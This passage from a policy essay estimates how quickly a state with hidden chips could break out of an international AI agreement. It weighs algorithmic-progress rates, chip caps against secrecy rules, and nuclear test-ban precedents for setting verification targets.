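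Governments could instead define the endpoint by what a model can do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. An inspector applying this definition would have to judge what a model might be able to do after changes that nobody has tried. Barnett warns that it may be impossible to know when governments are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, and therefore recommends acting early.

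Full recursive self-improvement, one of the endpoints in the LessWrong post, is also unclear. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that people define the term very differently. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about a violator and still report different breakout times.

Capability tests are not enough to estimate breakout time, because models become too capable for the tests to measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, measures the longest task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it said that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Two models that both reach 16 hours could be months of research apart, and an inspector could not tell which was closer to the endpoint. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that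 developers can also train a model to do well on standard tests without improving it as much at real work.

A model can also become more capable without further training. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they run for longer, so a count of training FLOP captures only part of the progress toward the endpoint. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips may need only a few to run.

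### How fast the computation shrinks

An Epoch AI post collects estimates of how much improvements in methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. The estimates come from Ho and colleagues (2024); Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025); *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025); and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), among others. The post also includes its author's best guess.

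| Source | What it covers | Compute needed falls each year by | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | main training stage only, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | mostly the main training stage | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly the main training stage | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Epoch AI | all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
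| MIRI | models released 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times |

MIRI's range belongs to its overall expectation of 20 times a year, which also takes other studies into account.

The state with 10,000 hidden chips needs 386 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, according to the formula in the section on MIRI's draft. The table shows how this time changes if methods keep improving and the state can use them.

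| Compute needed falls each year by | Run that starts after one year | Chips that could then finish in 386 days | Earliest possible finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 129 days | 3,333 | day 382 |
| 6 times | 64 days | 1,667 | day 334 |
| 16 times | 24 days | 625 | day 273 |
| 60 times | 6 days | 167 | day 220 |

Detection also becomes harder, because after a year at any of these rates the state could use a site with far fewer than 10,000 chips, the size that satellites can usually find.

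The last column counts from the start of the agreement and assumes that the state picks the best day to begin training. If methods improve fast enough, the state finishes sooner by waiting. If they improve 60-fold a year, it would leave its chips idle for 131 days, train for 89 and finish on day 220, instead of training from the first day and finishing on day 386. Waiting also makes the project harder to notice, since idle chips use little power.

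### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI sorted models into levels by their average score on ten tests. For each level, it found the models that had set a new record for low training compute and fitted a line through them. The median slope was a 16-fold drop in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These estimates rest on few data points because companies often don't publish how much compute they used.

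A single unusual model can distort this method's estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold improvement in a month, which compounds to more than 200-million-fold a year. One of MIRI's levels gave a slope of 30,000-fold a year.

A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models explained most of the result, because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author reran the analysis without those two models, the average fell from about 60× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. He still thought the post overestimated progress, partly because developers train newer models more closely to the tests, but he agreed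 that 3× per year was too low.

The statistical approaches also have problems. The Epoch AI post's author had assumed in an earlier paper that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate up to nine times too high.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figures describe how fast others can catch up to a capability that someone has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. A violator trying to pass every existing model has no stronger model to train on, so the rates of 16 to 60 times probably overstate how fast its task would get easier. They fit better when the endpoint is a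 level that someone else has already reached, as in matching a paused leader or copying a dangerous model.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on the growth of compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design it replaced in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in one of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, and a cap on their size would also slow the fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extending the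 trend to 10^23 FLOP.

### Whether AI speeds up the research

Past rates would be a poor guide if AI began to do much of the research. Developers say their models already do part of it, although Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace.

The effect depends on how much additional research improves the methods. Economists describe this with a number r, where each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI methods by 2^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better methods then let more AI researchers run on the same chips. If r is 1, each doubling of research takes as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so progress accelerates with no new chips. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer, so progress slows.

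Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that these estimates may be too high because they come from years when compute was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from bigger training runs. The estimates also measure the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers that can run depends on the efficiency of running a model. But some estimates assume that the compute needed falls only 3-fold a year, and a faster fall would give a higher r.

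*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loops through which better AI leads to better AI. A rough calculation from existing data suggests that these loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. An estimate of breakout time that is right today could therefore become wrong even if no one violates the agreement, as permitted models take over more of the research.

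Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, in which the most important algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. A hidden project with few chips might therefore be unable to find the next one, however many AI researchers it ran.

These arguments leave a wide range of possible outcomes. *The least understood driver of AI progress* expects limited compute to hold back a sudden acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance that software would improve by a factor of 100,000 in one year once AI automates the research. After a year at that rate, the example's 386-day run would take less than six minutes, and the breakout time would depend on other work, such as collecting data.

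Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by decades. Epoch AI says that the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model originally had a median date of about 2050, which the writer Scott Alexander thought was more than a decade too late because she had underestimated software progress. Her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s. The LessWrong author expected full self-improvement within one to two years. These forecasts don't all predict the same milestone, but none gives negotiators a date to work backwards from.

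### What followers have already shown

Some of the inputs are observable. Followers have caught up with leaders many times, and anyone can compare release dates, test scores and estimates of compute.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one came out about seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much compute as its GPT-3 from 2020 and scored far better on a standard test of knowledge. According to Epoch AI, this implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less compute.

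Such records are most useful for agreements against racing. They say much less about the time needed to reach superintelligence, which nobody has built.

Forecasters can also test estimates of the rate by making predictions and checking them later. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and was among the most efficient models for its level in September 2025. MIRI's post predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match it with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range of a factor of ten either way. The critic in the discussion predicted 3 × 10^23, with a narrower range. They disagreed about the method, but their central forecasts imply that the training compute needed would fall by factors of 20 and 13 in a year. The date has passed, so anyone with compute estimates for the newer models could score both forecasts, using the 2025 version of the test index because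 the index changes over time.

A test of breakout time itself would have to time a whole project. Researchers could give a team a fixed number of chips, published papers and an older model, and measure how long the team took to match a newer existing model. The measured time would include preparing data and repeating failed runs, which the chips-to-days formula leaves out. The trial would also be fairly safe, because the team would build nothing new.

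The breakout estimates of the AI Futures Project and Gan rest on judgements and formulas, and the LessWrong post reports no trial. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest analysed a survey of predictions about AI progress in 2025, but the survey covered progress in general. A later survey could have people predict how long a named violator would need to break out.

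### Bounds without a best estimate

Governments can reject a bad design without knowing its exact breakout time. Suppose that the other parties detect every violation at once and need 120 days to respond to the state with 10,000 hidden chips. The agreement then fails once the run takes less than 120 days. For a state that can use new methods as they appear, that happens after 13 months if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, after 8 months at 6-fold, after 5 at 16-fold and after 3 at 60-fold. Slower detection would make the agreement fail sooner. An agreement that lets research continue freely would therefore fail within about 13 months at any of the four rates, if 10^26 FLOP is the right endpoint.

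If reaching the endpoint takes ten times as much compute as estimated, the agreement lasts longer by the time it takes the compute requirement to fall tenfold. That is 25 months if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, and less than 7 months if it falls 60-fold a year. A large error about the endpoint therefore only postpones the agreement's failure. Barnett likewise expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

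A bound can also show that a rule is safe enough for a limited time. By the formula, a cluster of 16 chips would need 660 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the chips are 3.3 times as fast, as MIRI's draft assumes, and methods improve 60-fold in a year, the cluster would still need more than three years. After two years at that rate, it would need only about 20 days. A government could therefore leave such clusters unmonitored for a year with some confidence, if it had not set the endpoint too high.

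### Two designs at four rates

Negotiators who only have to choose between two designs may not need to know the breakout time in months. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s and the other parties can afford only one form of protection.

Under a chip cap, the state still has 10,000 hidden chips. It can use every new method, and it can save a tenth of the training by stealing the best permitted model.

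A secrecy rule protects algorithms and model weights. The state keeps all 100,000 chips but has to train from scratch with the methods known when the agreement began. Training the dangerous model with those methods takes 10^26 FLOP.

On the first day, breakout takes 347 days under the chip cap and 39 days under the secrecy rule, where it remains constant. Breakout time under the cap falls as methods improve.

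| Compute needed falls each year by | Chip cap, violation after 1 year | Chip cap, violation after 2 years | Secrecy rule | Secrecy rule becomes better after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 116 days | 39 days | 39 days | 24 months |
| 6 times | 58 days | 10 days | 39 days | 15 months |
| 16 times | 22 days | 1.4 days | 39 days | 9.5 months |
| 60 times | 6 days | 2 hours | 39 days | 6.4 months |

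The rate affects whether the chip cap or the secrecy rule is better only for violations between about six months and two years after the agreement starts. For a violation after one year, for example, the chip cap is better at rates of 3 and 6 times, and the secrecy rule is better at 16 and 60. The chip cap is better at all four rates for earlier violations, and the secrecy rule is better at all four for later ones.

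The comparison needs fewer inputs than either breakout time. The chip cap is better as long as

r^t < 9

r is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year (not the measure of returns to research), and t is the number of years since the agreement began. The 9 is the tenfold cut in chips multiplied by the nine tenths of the training that the thief still has to do. The size of the dangerous run and the speed of the chips affect both designs equally, so they cancel out. The designs can therefore be ranked without knowing how much compute is dangerous, the input about which experts disagree most, but not without knowing how fast that amount falls.

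In practice, some progress would leak despite secrecy. If a violator still got half of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the chip cap would stay ahead for twice as long, which is 13 months at the fastest rate of progress and four years at the slowest. The cap might also slow progress if large improvements depend on large experiments. If it cut the rate from sixfold a year to threefold, it would stay ahead for 24 months instead of 15.

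AI that can do its own research would favour secrecy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software progress can accelerate on its own, limits on hardware will not keep AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. In that case, guarding the weights of a model able to start that process would matter more, from the first day, than the number of chips.

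The table also leaves out detection time. A site with 100,000 chips is much easier to find than one with 10,000, so the secrecy rule could have the larger margin even early in the agreement.

### What an estimate should state

A single figure such as "one year" would hide most of this. A usable estimate would give a range, specify the endpoint and the violator, and include an expiry date, because it becomes less accurate with age.

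The next table shows this for the state with 10,000 hidden chips. The shorter time uses the faster chips that MIRI's draft assumes, with compute falling 50-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's 80% range. The longer time uses the slower chips, with compute falling 2-fold a year, the bottom of the range.

| Age of the estimate | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| New | 117 days | 386 days |
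| 3 months | 44 days | 324 days |
| 6 months | 17 days | 273 days |
| 12 months | 2 days | 193 days |

When the estimate is new, the longer breakout time is about three times the shorter. A year later it is more than 80 times the shorter, so an annual review would come too late to be much use. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year, the breakout time halves every 3.6 months. The one-year estimate for Iran, by contrast, could stay valid as long as Iran kept to the limits.

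An estimate for this case might read: "A state with 10,000 hidden H100s, access to all published research and no stolen weights would need 17 to 273 days to train a model that would take 10^26 FLOP with the methods available on 1 January, if it began on 1 July." A reader could dispute each part of this estimate. For example, the state might have stolen weights, or the dangerous model might need only 10^25 FLOP.

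Governments could narrow the range of estimates by requiring companies to report how much compute they use and how well the resulting models perform. Much of the uncertainty exists because outside researchers have to guess these figures. Companies would be reluctant, since the same data would show rivals how efficient their methods are.

### Who would choose the target

Better estimates would not tell governments how much breakout time is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy.

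Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and did not agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

The target for an AI breakout time would be a similar judgement. Experts can estimate how long a run takes and how likely inspectors are to find a site, but political leaders have to decide how long they need to respond and what chance of failure they will accept. The LessWrong post's one-year minimum is such a judgement.

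When estimates span a wide range, each side of a political debate can choose the ones that suit it. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on the rock, the construction and other signs that the test might leave. Opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, and supporters stressed how difficult the method was. With AI, someone who wanted to defeat an agreement could truthfully quote the 2 days in the last row of the table of ages, and someone who wanted to pass it could just as truthfully quote the 193.

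Daley proposes that governments agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who funds the tests, have independent teams repeat them, and publish the uncertainty. A jointly trusted panel could handle the sensitive parts. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles, he says, and these could begin unofficially before any treaty exists.

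Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality, while a country that expects to win a lasting lead in AI has little reason to accept a long breakout time. A longer target also affects more than chips, since it requires closer inspection, and each additional measure may reveal something about a country's military computing or its companies' methods. Daley expects that worry to make governments restrict access. The remaining uncertainty would then lead their rivals to demand more access. Insisting on a breakout time of three years instead of one could therefore make an agreement safer in theory but harder to reach.
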